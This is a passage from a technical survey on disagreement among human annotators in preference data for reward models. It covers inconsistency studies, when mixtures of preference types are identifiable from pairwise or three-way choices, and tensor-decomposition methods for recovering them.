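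People seem steadier when a choice rests on a few listed facts. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients, each described by eight features, should receive a kidney. They analysed responses from 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Every session repeated the same six comparisons twice, reordering the features and patients each time to make the repeats harder to recognise. On average, people departed from their own usual choice between 6 and 20 percent of the time, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs. If everyone were equally unsteady, two answers from one person would conflict about 11 to 32 percent of the time. For a comparison that split the population evenly, τ would then be at least 0.36, which means more persistent disagreement than in the running example.

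Some of the changes were more than random noise. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and found that the models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Some participants came to rely more on the feature they cared about most, while others kept changing the weight they gave to different features. A model with fixed types cannot represent either kind of change.

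General views about AI appear more stable than particular choices. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people who had described their preferred chatbot behaviour two years earlier for PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. When shown their old descriptions, 92 percent agreed that these still reflected their preferences. But when they rated and ranked four conversations in one sitting, their ratings and rankings put the same chatbot first only 69 percent of the time.

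Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some annotations express no preference. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues found that when an annotator rated two very similar items on a 100-point scale, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of cases in PRISM and 36 percent in PluriHarms, a dataset of judgements about how harmful prompts are. One PRISM annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

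One study classified 44 PRISM cases in which an annotator had given identical content clearly different ratings. It attributed 25 to the lack of any real preference and 14 to preferences that the annotator had made up on the spot. For example, one person rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. The cases were selected for being inconsistent, so these proportions don't show how often annotators lack preferences. A rating can also move by 15 points without changing which of two answers the person would pick. The study is a strong warning about ratings, but it gives no error rate for pairwise choices.

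### The cost of misreading disagreement

Removing inconsistent annotators changes whose judgements count. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Part of this difference may be a ceiling effect, because someone who rates everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, but filtering by consistency would still remove more of the annotators who gave lower ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts.

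Some methods treat disagreement between annotators as noise. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that each comparison has one true preference, estimates how often each annotator reports it correctly, and drops comparisons where the predicted truth is a tie. This is sensible if disagreement comes from carelessness. But if a large group and a small group have different preferences, the method would tend to give the smaller group low reliability scores because it disagrees with the larger one.

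The opposite mistake is to treat all persistent disagreement as a difference in values. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can be consistent. Their disagreement adds to τ, but clearer instructions might remove it. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks cannot detect this problem, and Saravanan and colleagues warn that τ includes stable differences in how people understand the task.

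### Ties and hidden differences

According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), datasets of human preferences rarely let annotators express indifference, since such a label seems to carry no useful information about the two answers. When annotators had the option in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, they called ties in 148 of the 821 judgements that passed quality checks, or 18 percent. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, individual annotators' tie rates ranged from zero to 26 percent, and those who called more ties agreed less with the consensus. A measured α therefore partly reflects how readily people call a tie.

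It is also optimistic to assume that people without a preference choose as if flipping a fair coin. If they tend to pick the longer answer, their choices shift the win rate, and the developer can no longer recover even μ.

An even split can also hide a large difference that annotators fail to notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by writing the log-odds of a choice as

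η + β · Δ,

where Δ is the reward gap that a careful reader would see, β measures how much attention the comparison gets, and η is a default such as a preference for a familiar format. Suppose a careful reader would pick the better answer 90 percent of the time, which makes Δ equal to log 9. With β = 0.1 and no default, hurried annotators pick it only 55 percent of the time. Finding the better answer from their choices takes roughly 100 times as many labels as it would at full attention.

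Repeating comparisons doesn't solve this problem, because a flaw that everyone overlooks produces the same choices as a pair of equally good answers. A tie option might make things worse by inviting people to call two answers equal when they have missed a flaw in one. Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot separate rewards, attention and defaults. As evidence that attention varies, Xing reports cycles that sampling noise doesn't explain in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two language models' answers. Uneven attention could cause these cycles, but so could a mixture of types, like the three-type population whose majority preferences formed a cycle.

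### Anchor labels

Comparisons alone also cannot fix both the mean and the spread of an answer's reward, which is why Fang and colleagues added their two yes-or-no labels, or *anchor labels*. Call the low standard t₁ and the high standard t₂, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which the cumulative normal distribution equals the probabilities of clearing them. The answer's standard deviation s and mean r are then

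s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s · z₁.

If the standards are at −1 and +1, an answer that clears the low one 84 percent of the time and the high one 16 percent of the time has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1. Its mean is then 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the rates are 69 and 31 percent, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

This determines the size of the spread but not its source. A standard deviation of 2 could arise because people have different tastes or because each person's opinion varies from one reading to the next. Only repeated judgements by the same people can distinguish these two causes. Labels derived from a single outside score for each answer, like those in Fang and colleagues' experiments, cannot directly show how much people differ.

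### Groups or a continuum

Even a perfect estimate of τ wouldn't show that people fall into distinct types. In the running example, half of the population has m = 1/2 on pair (1, 2) and the other half has m = −1/2. Suppose instead that m is spread evenly between −0.87 and 0.87, with no groups at all. The average is still zero, the variance is still 1/4, and the distribution is still symmetric, so up to three judgements per person look exactly the same in both cases. With four judgements per person, the chance that all the answers match is 32.0 percent for the two types and 32.7 percent for the continuum. In practice, evidence for groups has to come from patterns across different questions.

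Several studies find patterns in how annotators disagree, but few test whether these reflect real groups. A case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that particular annotators consistently agreed or disagreed with one another, which random noise would not produce. *Who and What?* (2026) suggests that much of the variation in labels comes from individuals' reactions to particular items rather than from characteristics such as their background. If that is right, demographic categories would be poor substitutes for hidden groups.

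*Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) sorted 348 people who had labelled English texts as sexist or not into three clusters. Members of these clusters answered "yes" to 22, 44 and 64 percent of texts on average, which could easily be three parts of a continuum. The silhouette score, which measures how well separated clusters are on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.43. People spread evenly along a line and divided into three equal groups would score about 0.59, but the study used several features, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. For Spanish, the silhouette score was higher with two clusters than with three, but one of the two contained people with "yes" rates from 7 to 89 percent, and the study used three.

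*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that workers comparing chatbot answers could be grouped by similarity, but it relied on heatmaps and plots of only 21 to 40 people. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked language models separately for 115 active Chatbot Arena users and concluded that the overall ranking fails to capture most users' preferences. But these users asked about different topics, and a ranking based on one person's votes will differ from the overall ranking partly by chance.

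A more demanding test checks whether knowing who made a choice helps predict that person's later choices. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, fitted a reward model with a part shared by everyone and a personal adjustment for each user. They used two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, the second of which contains preferences from five countries. For 200 English-language users from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each, the model predicted about 67 percent of unseen choices, compared with 64 percent for the starting reward model. Removing all the personal adjustments changed the accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In both datasets, a user's own fitted rewards predicted their choices no better than the fitted rewards of another user chosen at random.

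The method does detect large differences. In a synthetic population with strongly opposed tastes, using a person's own rewards instead of someone else's raised accuracy by 40 points. The method also found an artificial preference that Eldagla and colleagues added to the PRISM data. The null result is therefore evidence against large, stable differences, whether grouped or continuous. It doesn't rule out smaller differences, or differences in qualities that the underlying language model's representation of the text doesn't capture. A model with a few types of annotator could also detect weaker differences than this method can, because it would pool the judgements of everyone in a type.

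*PRISM-X* found a similar result when real users judged the tuned models. Participants picked the first reply from a model tuned to their own past ratings in 32 percent of trials, and the one from a model tuned to everyone's ratings in 28.5 percent. After longer conversations, Kirk and colleagues found no significant difference in how often participants ranked each model first, though the personal model scored 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale.

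The kidney study gives more reason to expect stable differences. Models trained on one person's choices made fewer errors than a GPT-2 model trained on everyone's, even for the least consistent participants. The individual and pooled models were of different kinds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on one person's choices. Each choice involved the same eight features, so 60 comparisons per session could be enough to estimate how a person weighed them. Chatbot answers differ in far more ways, and a few hundred comparisons may be too few to learn which differences matter to one person.

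## When comparison data can reveal the types

If a population consists of a few types, a developer who wants to find them needs to know whether any amount of data would be enough. A model is *identifiable* from a given form of data if only one set of parameters fits the exact probabilities that unlimited data of that form would show. Here the parameters are the types' scores and the mixing weights. Two sets count as the same if they differ only in how the types are named or by a constant factor on all of one type's scores.

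The running example is not identifiable from anonymous comparisons, because other populations would produce the same win rates. One is a uniform population with the pooled model's scores, (5, 5, 3). Another is a population in which half of the people have the scores (3, 3, 1) and the other half (1, 1, 1). In that second population, nobody disagrees about short and thorough answers. Half of the people like both better than answer 3, and the rest have no preferences.

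One reason comparison data can fail to reveal the types is that it gives too few equations. With n answers there are n(n − 1)/2 win rates, and each gives one equation. Two types have n − 1 score ratios each and one mixing weight between them, for a total of 2n − 1 unknowns. Three answers give 3 equations for 5 unknowns, and four give 6 for 7. Five is the smallest number of answers that gives enough equations, with 10 for 9 unknowns.

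### Opposite tastes cancel out

Adding more answers doesn't always solve the problem. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives a very short proof of this. It describes each answer by a list of features, such as how relevant or informative it is, and each person by a vector b of the weights they give those features. The person's reward for an answer is the weighted sum of its features. If d is the first answer's features minus the second's, the person prefers the first answer with probability σ(b·d).

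Now let half of the population have the vector b and the other half −b. The first answer wins with probability

½ σ(b·d) + ½ σ(−b·d) = ½,

because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). Every pair of answers is a coin toss, whatever b is and however many answers there are.

The same cancellation happens inside any population that contains some people with opposite tastes. Let f(b) be the density of people with vector b. Since σ(t) − ½ changes sign when t does, the win rate equals

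½ + ½ ∫ (σ(b·d) − ½) (f(b) − f(−b)) db.

Anonymous comparisons depend only on the difference between the density at b and the density at −b. This difference is 20 percentage points if 60 percent of people have the preference vector b and 40 percent have −b, or if 20 percent have b and everyone else is indifferent. The two populations therefore have identical win rates for every pair, even though the first is divided into two large camps that completely disagree and the second has a minority whose preference nobody opposes.

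If no two people in a population have opposite preference vectors, no other population has the same differences f(b) − f(−b), where f(b) is the share of people with vector b. For every vector b that someone has, f(−b) is zero, so the difference is f(b). Any other population with the same differences must therefore have at least as large a share at every b. Since the shares in each population sum to one, the two populations must be identical. This argument does not apply if tastes follow a bell curve that covers every possible vector, because everyone then has some opposites in the population.

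### Two types and at least five items

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, proved that anonymous pairwise comparisons among at least five items determine a mixture of two BTL types for almost all parameter values, even when the mixing weights are unknown. Mathematicians call this *generic identifiability*. Any exceptions form a set of measure zero, so drawing the scores and the weight at random from a continuous range would produce an exception with probability zero.

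The proof rewrites the win-rate equations as polynomials. Zhang and colleagues first prove that if such a system has at least k solutions for almost all parameter values, and exactly k at one well-behaved value, then it has exactly k almost everywhere. Here k is 2, because swapping the names of the types always gives a second solution. They therefore need only one suitable example, and chose the scores (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and (1, 8, 9, 3, 2) with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. They used the computer algebra program Magma to confirm that the equations have no other solutions. Each item beyond these five adds linear equations for its two unknown scores.

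This is compatible with the mirror-image proof. Two types over five items are exact opposites only if all four score ratios of one are the reciprocals of the other's, and randomly drawn scores would never meet that condition exactly. The theorem also assumes two types, while Chidambaram and colleagues allow any distribution of tastes. In their survey of the Bradley-Terry model, Fang and colleagues say that the theorem closed a long-standing gap but that many others remain open.

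With complete rankings, generic identifiability can hold for many more types than strict identifiability. According to the same survey, complete rankings of n ≥ 6 items generically identify a Plackett-Luce mixture of up to ⌊(n − 2)/2⌋! types, but exceptions exist once the number of types reaches (n + 1)/2. With ten items, a mixture of 6 to 24 types is therefore generically but not strictly identifiable.

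Cases of measure zero can still be important. Populations that split exactly in half also have measure zero, so the theorem for unknown weights gives no guarantee about them. Two groups with nearly opposite tastes may be a natural case on a polarised political question. In the population with 60 percent at b and 40 percent at −b, changing one score of the smaller type by 1 percent might make the types identifiable, but it changes no win rate by more than 0.1 percentage points. It would take roughly a million comparisons to distinguish the result from a population that is 80 percent indifferent.

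The theorem doesn't provide a practical method either. It shows that a system of equations has only one solution when the win rates are exact, but a developer has only noisy estimates of them. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm could recover the scores with computation and data that grow only polynomially. The theorem also assumes that people compare all ten pairs among the same five items. Language-model datasets often have just two answers per prompt, so a reward model has to connect different prompts through features of the text, which the theorem doesn't cover.

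### When questions about three items fail

Asking people about more than two items at a time adds information, but not always enough to reveal the types. Oh and Shah give an example from earlier work by Ammar and colleagues, in which two populations rank four items, a, b, c and d. Each population has two equally common types, and members of a type always rank the items in the same order. The orders are abcd and badc in the first population, and bacd and abdc in the second.

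| Items shown | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | half abc, half bac | half bac, half abc |
| a, b, d | half abd, half bad | half bad, half abd |
| a, c, d | half acd, half adc | half acd, half adc |
| b, c, d | half bcd, half bdc | half bcd, half bdc |

The two populations match in every row, so even a complete ranking of three items from each of a million people would not distinguish them. Pairwise comparisons would not either, because a ranking of three items determines how each pair of them compares.

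Two judgements by one person, comparing a with b and then c with d, are enough to tell the two populations apart. In the first population, anyone who prefers a to b also prefers c to d. In the second, anyone who prefers a to b prefers d to c. If a and c are short answers and b and d are thorough ones, people in the first population have a consistent preference about length, while in the second their preference depends on which pair they are judging.

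Fixed orders are a limiting case of the MNL model, in which the scores are infinitely far apart. With finite scores, the two populations' comparisons differ slightly. For example, if each type scores its items 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 in order of preference, a beats c 99.0 percent of the time in the first population and 95.4 percent in the second. The gap shrinks toward zero as the scores spread out. Oh and Shah also report a general version of the result, in which some mixtures of at most n/2 types over n items cannot be distinguished using questions about log n items.

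### Several judgements by the same person

Linked judgements also help in the running example. The table compares the three populations with identical pairwise win rates. The covariances assume that each person judges two different pairs and that the judgements are independent given the person's type. The last column gives the probability that a random person picks answer 3 from all three answers.

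| Population | Covariance of pairs (1, 2) and (1, 3) | Covariance of pairs (1, 3) and (2, 3) | Chance of picking answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types A and B | 1/8 | −1/16 | 1/5 (20.0%) |
| Half (3, 3, 1), half (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 1/16 | 5/21 (23.8%) |
| Everyone (5, 5, 3) | 0 | 0 | 3/13 (23.1%) |

With types A and B, people who prefer answer 1 to answer 3 are less likely than others to prefer answer 2 to answer 3. In the second population, they are more likely to, because they probably belong to the half that has preferences. In the uniform population, a person's first choice doesn't help predict their next one.

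Averages and covariances still don't always determine the types. An even split between two profiles can have the same averages and covariances as an uneven split between two others, where the common type is near the average and the rare type is further away. Products of three judgements by the same annotator can reveal the difference. Oh and Shah's method uses these products, so it needs annotators who have each judged at least three pairs.

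The guarantee also requires that no type's profile is a linear combination of the others. Two types with exactly opposite preferences violate this condition, because one profile is the other with every sign reversed. The covariances would still distinguish this population from an indifferent one, but the guarantee doesn't apply.

With enough judgements from one person, a developer could learn that person's preferences without any types. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that the log-odds of each choice equal b·d, which gives a linear equation in b. If the reward depends on 50 features, the probabilities of 50 sufficiently different choices determine b. A single recorded choice doesn't reveal its probability, so in practice the developer would need more than 50 judgements. A neural reward model may use thousands of features, so Chidambaram and colleagues consider it unrealistic to learn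 each person's preferences this way. With types, each person needs to judge only a few pairs.

### Choosing among three responses

If a dataset has no annotator IDs, three-way choices offer another way to identify the types. In *Learning a Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits*, Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins (2018) construct two populations that split evenly on every pair. Each population consists of a type and its exact opposite, in equal numbers. In one version of their example, half of the first population has the scores (3, 3, 1) and the other half has (1/3, 1/3, 1). The two halves of the second population have the scores (3, 1/3, 1) and (1/3, 3, 1).

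When people choose among all three answers, they pick answer 3 37 percent of the time (13/35) in the first population and 23 percent (3/13) in the second. Half of the first population likes answer 3 best, while everyone in the second ranks it second. Pairwise win rates do not distinguish the two populations, but a three-way choice reveals an answer that many people find acceptable and few like best.

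Chidambaram and colleagues connect this idea to a theorem that Fox and colleagues proved in 2012 for economists' models of consumer choice. Under its conditions, one choice per person from at least three options determines the entire distribution of b, with no limit on the number of types. Annotators only have to name their favourite, so they don't need to rank the other two. The theorem has three further conditions:

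- The distribution of b must not have extremely heavy tails. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify.
- The options' features must vary freely over a region around zero, which for language models requires answers that differ in many independent ways.
- People's tastes must be unrelated to the options they see.

The theorem also assumes that rewards are linear in known features, and Chidambaram and colleagues leave more general reward models as an open problem.

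More basically, this evidence depends on each type obeying the MNL model exactly. In the running example, the evidence for hidden types is that people pick answer 3 from the full set 20.0 percent of the time, rather than the 23.1 percent that a uniform population would produce. But a single type that violates Luce's axiom could produce the same rate. Chierichetti and colleagues note that mixtures of MNL models can approximate any model in which people pick the option with the highest randomly drawn value. The fitted "types" could therefore describe correlated errors within each person rather than groups of people.

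Same-annotator comparisons don't rely on this assumption, because they require only that a person's judgements are independent given the person's type. They can also need fewer people. In the running example, about 240 people would have to judge both pair (1, 2) and pair (1, 3) for the covariance to be two standard errors above zero. Distinguishing 20.0 from 23.1 percent equally clearly takes about 680 three-way choices, even if the developer already knows the pairwise win rates exactly.

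### Combining pairs and triples

For two equally common types, Chierichetti and colleagues prove that pairwise and three-way choice probabilities always determine the scores. Their algorithm first solves the problem for three items at a time, using the three pairs and the triple. Each solution labels the types arbitrarily, so the first type in one solution may be the second in another. To match the labels, the algorithm looks for two "anchor" items whose score ratio differs between the types. It then solves for every other item together with the anchors and uses their ratio to tell which score belongs to which type.

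The algorithm needs about 6n sets of two or three items if it can choose its questions as it goes, and about 2n² if it has to choose them all in advance. The algorithm assumes that each question returns the exact probability of every choice, so a developer would have to ask many people about each set.

Unequal weights bring back exceptions. In another of Chierichetti and colleagues' examples, two thirds of each population belong to one type and one third to another. All the items except item 1 have a score of 1. In the first population, the larger type gives item 1 a score of 4/9 and the smaller type gives it 64. In the second population, these scores are 4 and 0. (The zero keeps the arithmetic simple, and a small adjustment makes every score positive.)

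| Number of items shown | First population picks item 1 | Second population picks item 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| 4 | 40.4% | 38.1% |

Pairwise and three-way choices cannot distinguish these two populations, no matter how many are collected, even though one has a minority that strongly prefers item 1 and the other has a minority that never picks it.

Tang (2020), in *Learning an Arbitrary Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits*, proves that for two types with any known mixing weight, identifiability fails only on a set of measure zero. Based on numerical experiments, Tang conjectures that there are no exceptions when there are four items and people choose from sets of every size. Assuming that identifiability holds for some fixed number of items, Tang gives a learning algorithm that needs a polynomially growing amount of data. But people must choose from all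 n items, or all but one, so with 20 candidate answers they would have to read 19 or 20 at a time. Tang leaves open how to estimate an unknown mixing weight efficiently, and whether small sets would be enough.

Zhang and colleagues' method also applies to these forms of data. It can be used to show that anonymous three-way choices alone generically identify two types when there are at least four items, whereas pairwise comparisons require at least five.

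### Correlated rewards

A population without distinct types can still have structure worth learning. People who like one thorough answer may tend to like others, even if their tastes vary continuously. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, represent such correlations with a *correlated probit model*. Each time someone chooses, the model draws rewards for all n items from a multivariate normal distribution with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, and the person picks the item with the highest reward. A positive covariance between two items means that people who like one tend to like the other.

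In this model, pairwise data never determine μ and Σ if there are at least three items, because infinitely many other combinations give the same pairwise win rates. As with the normal reward distributions discussed earlier, a larger spread can offset a larger average gap. If all the means are zero, each item in a pair wins half the time, whatever the correlations.

Best-of-three choices solve the problem. Combined with pairwise win rates, they give the probability of every ranking of three items, because

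P(i > j > k) = P(j beats k) − P(j is the favourite of the three).

In the running example, the order 3, 1, 2 must have probability 1/2 − 2/5 = 1/10. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that these ranking probabilities determine μ and Σ, apart from shifts and changes of scale that don't affect anyone's choices. They recover the parameters for three items at a time, then combine the results.

They also give an algorithm that estimates every entry of μ and Σ to within ε. The number of three-way rankings it needs grows in proportion to n²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, and they prove that no method can improve on this growth rate. But their bound also includes a factor of 1/γ²⁴, where γ is the probability of the rarest ordering of any three items. If γ is 0.1, this factor is 10²⁴, so the bound gives no useful estimate of how many rankings a real project would need.

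The next table sets out what each form of data can determine. "Almost always" means that the exceptions have measure zero.

| Data from each person | What unlimited data determine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| One pairwise comparison | Two types over at least five items, almost always | Opposite tastes cancel, and nobody has proved that an efficient method exists |
| One choice among three | Two types over at least four items, almost always; any distribution of linear rewards, under Fox and colleagues' conditions | Every type must obey the MNL model |
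| One choice, from a pair for some people and a triple for others | Two equally common types, always; two unequal types, almost always; the means and correlations of normal rewards | Depends on the assumed choice model |
| A full ranking of n ≥ 6 items | Up to ⌊(n − 2)/2⌋! Plackett-Luce types, almost always | Ranking many long answers is slow |
| At least three linked comparisons | Several types' profiles and weights | No profile may be a linear combination of the others |
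| Very many linked comparisons | That person's own rewards | The number needed grows with the number of features |

### Experiments with three-way choices

Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on a simulated population designed to be difficult for pairwise data. They used 990 phrases from a personality questionnaire, each scoring −1, 0 or +1 on one of five traits. "Act wild and crazy", for example, scores +1 on extraversion. They simulated three types of people. The first type, 30 percent of the population, favoured openness and extraversion and disliked neuroticism. The second, also 30 percent, had the opposite tastes. The remaining 40 percent favoured conscientiousness and agreeableness.

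Each simulated person chose once, from either two or three phrases. The team fitted the types with EM-DPO, which alternates between estimating each person's type and training a separate language model for each type. For each type, they then took the best of these models and measured how often it preferred the phrase that a person of that type had chosen.

| Training | First type | Its opposite | Third type |
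|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, one model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices raised accuracy by 6.9 points for the first type and 3.4 points for its opposite. For the third type, accuracy fell by 1.7 points, and ordinary DPO did better than either version of EM-DPO. According to the theory, the third type had less to gain because the two opposite types cancel out in pairwise data. The population then looks as if 40 percent of people are of the third type and everyone else is indifferent, so a single model trained on such data learns mainly the third type's preferences.

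Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that EM-DPO with three-way choices performs best on both of their measures, but the accuracy figures for the third type don't support this. The other measure, the reward margin, is how strongly a model favours the chosen phrase over a rejected one. It did rise with three-way choices for all three types, from 0.12 to 0.15, from 0.13 to 0.42, and from 0.59 to 0.73.

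The experiment is fairly weak evidence for the practical value of three-way choices. The team lists 256 evaluation examples, which would give each accuracy a standard error of about 3 points. Choosing the best of several models for each type also pushes the results above 50 percent even if the models have learned nothing. A choice among three phrases shows that the favourite beat two others, so it would carry more information than a pairwise choice even if identifiability were not a problem. A fairer comparison would be with two or three linked pairwise judgements from each person, which the experiment didn't include. Even with three-way choices, the models for the two opposite types scored almost 20 points below those trained with known types.

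Cherapanamjeri and colleagues instead tested how well each model could predict a person's preference between two items from that person's ranking of four others. On synthetic data with zero means and random correlations, a probit model trained on best-of-three choices was right 67 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the same model trained on pairs and 50 percent for an MNL model.

The advantage mostly disappeared on real ratings of films, jokes and sushi. Training on best-of-three choices improved the probit model, usually by one to five points. But in 14 of 16 comparisons it only matched the median accuracy of the MNL model, which ignores the person's earlier rankings, and in another it was one point worse. It did better only on a sushi dataset in which every participant had ranked every item, scoring 68 percent against 66. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute the small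 gains to strong differences in average popularity, which make many choices predictable without using any information about the person.

Modeling correlations can change a decision even when it barely improves predictions. The team used the sushi models to design a two-item menu. The MNL model's menu had two kinds of tuna, which were both popular but tended to appeal to the same people. The menu from the model trained on best-of-three choices replaced one of them with sea urchin, which divides opinion but appeals more to people who don't like tuna.

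## Recovering each type's profile by tensor decomposition

The first step of Oh and Shah's method estimates a profile and a mixing weight for each hidden type from the annotators' rows of +1, −1 and 0. It treats each compared pair as a separate question with two possible answers and doesn't use the BTL formula, so it would work just as well on survey responses.

Most of this step comes from *Learning Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions using Spectral Decompositions* (Jain and Oh, 2013), which introduced the algorithm that Oh and Shah call SpectralDist. The algorithm's core method decomposes a three-way array of numbers, and *Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models* (Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues, 2012) had already analysed it. Jain and Oh assume that every annotator judges every pair, but Oh and Shah extended the algorithm, and the proof that it works, to annotators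 who each judge only a few.

The general strategy is the *method of moments*, which means computing averages from the data, writing each average as an equation in the unknown parameters, and solving the equations. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (Janzamin, Ge and colleagues, 2019) traces it to Karl Pearson, who showed in 1894 that the first six moments of a mixture of two bell curves determine its parameters. Such equations can be very hard to solve, but here they have a special structure that makes them manageable.

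### From judgements to moments

Suppose a study covers N pairs and each annotator judges ℓ of them, chosen at random. For two different pairs, k and m, the product of an annotator's entries is +1 or −1 if the annotator judged both pairs, and 0 otherwise. An annotator judges both with probability ℓ(ℓ − 1)/(N(N − 1)).

Write Pₐ(k) for type a's profile entry for pair k. Judgements are independent given the type, so the expected product for an annotator of type a who judged both pairs is Pₐ(k)Pₐ(m). Dividing the average product by the chance of judging both pairs therefore gives an estimate of

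M₂(k, m) = Σ qₐ Pₐ(k) Pₐ(m),

where the sum runs over the types. This is the *second moment*, an N × N matrix. The *third moment* uses three judgements by the same annotator:

M₃(k, m, n) = Σ qₐ Pₐ(k) Pₐ(m) Pₐ(n).

It is an N × N × N array, or *tensor*. The correction factor is now ℓ(ℓ − 1)(ℓ − 2)/(N(N − 1)(N − 2)), which is zero when ℓ is 2, so the method needs at least three judgements per annotator.

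(Oh and Shah's main text gives the first factor as ℓ²/N², which is accurate only when ℓ is large. With three judgements out of 45 pairs, it would make the estimated second moment about a third too small. Their proof uses the exact factor.)

In the running example, type A has the profile (1/2, 1/2, 0) and type B has (−1/2, 0, 1/2), for the pairs (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3). With half of the population in each type, M₂ is 1/8 times the matrix with rows

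(2, 1, −1), (1, 1, 0), (−1, 0, 1).

The second entry in the first row, for example, is ½ × (½ × ½) + ½ × (−½ × 0) = 1/8. For now, we assume that we know every entry of both moments exactly.

Each type contributes one term to each moment, made only of products of its own profile entries. Here, *tensor decomposition* means splitting M₃ back into these terms. Janzamin and colleagues describe the same structure in collections of documents, where a document's hidden topic corresponds to an annotator's hidden type and its words correspond to the annotator's judgements.

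### Why the second moment is not enough

Many different sets of types have the same second moment, so the types can't be recovered from M₂ alone, although splitting it up would be simpler. Rabanser, Shchur and Günnemann (2017), in *Introduction to Tensor Decompositions and their Applications in Machine Learning*, illustrate the problem with the psychologist Charles Spearman's 1904 attempt to explain students' test scores by two underlying abilities. A table of scores can be split into two abilities in infinitely many ways, and the scores don't determine which split is correct.

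To see why, let B be the matrix whose columns are the vectors √qₐ Pₐ, so that M₂ = BBᵀ. For any rotation R, (BR)(BR)ᵀ = BRRᵀBᵀ = BBᵀ, so the columns of BR describe a different set of types with the same M₂.

The table compares types A and B with a population produced by rotating B by about 8 degrees.

| | Types A and B | Rotated population |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing weights | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.64 and 0.36 |
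| First profile | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (3/8, 7/16, 1/16) |
| Second profile | (−1/2, 0, 1/2) | (−2/3, −1/12, 7/12) |
| Average outcomes | (0, 1/4, 1/4) | (0, 1/4, 1/4) |
| Second moment | M₂ | M₂ |
| M₃ for the three different pairs | 0 | 0.018 |

The average outcomes match as well, so no amount of data on single judgements and pairs of judgements would distinguish these populations. Their third moments differ, however. The rotated profiles don't fit the BTL model exactly, but SpectralDist doesn't check for that.

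Fixing one of the third moment's three pairs shows what that moment adds. This leaves a matrix, called a slice, in which each type's contribution to M₂ is multiplied by that type's profile entry for the fixed pair. If the fixed pair is (1, 2), the multiplier is 1/2 for type A and −1/2 for type B. Adding twice this slice to M₂ doubles type A's contribution and cancels type B's. The result is 1/4 times the matrix with rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), which contains only products of type A's profile entries.

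In practice, we don't know the multipliers in advance. But Rabanser and colleagues point out that every slice must be a combination of the same simple matrices, with only the multipliers changing. A rotated set of types that reproduces M₂ therefore can't, in general, reproduce all the slices too.

### Whitening

SpectralDist first uses M₂ to simplify M₃. It finds the eigenvectors of M₂, which are the directions that the matrix stretches without turning, and their eigenvalues, which are the amounts of stretching. In the running example these are:

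- (2, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 3/8
- (0, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 1/8
- (1, −1, 1), with eigenvalue 0

Two eigenvalues are nonzero, so there are two types, provided no type's profile is a combination of the others'. The profiles lie in the plane spanned by the first two eigenvectors, so the algorithm can ignore the third direction.

It then rescales each of the remaining directions by one over the square root of its eigenvalue. If U contains the unit eigenvectors and Σ the nonzero eigenvalues, this applies the matrix W = UΣ^(−1/2). Here it sends a profile (x, y, z) to the two numbers

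⅔(2x + y − z) and 2(y + z).

Type A's profile becomes (1, 1) and type B's becomes (−1, 1). The original profiles were 120 degrees apart, and the new vectors are perpendicular.

This happens for any mixture that meets the condition on the profiles. The rescaling turns M₂ into the identity matrix, so the vectors vₐ = √qₐ WᵀPₐ satisfy

Σ vₐvₐᵀ = I.

There are as many of these vectors as dimensions, so they must be perpendicular and have length 1. Without the factor √qₐ, a type's vector has length 1/√qₐ, which is √2 in the example and would be 5 for a type with 4 percent of the population.

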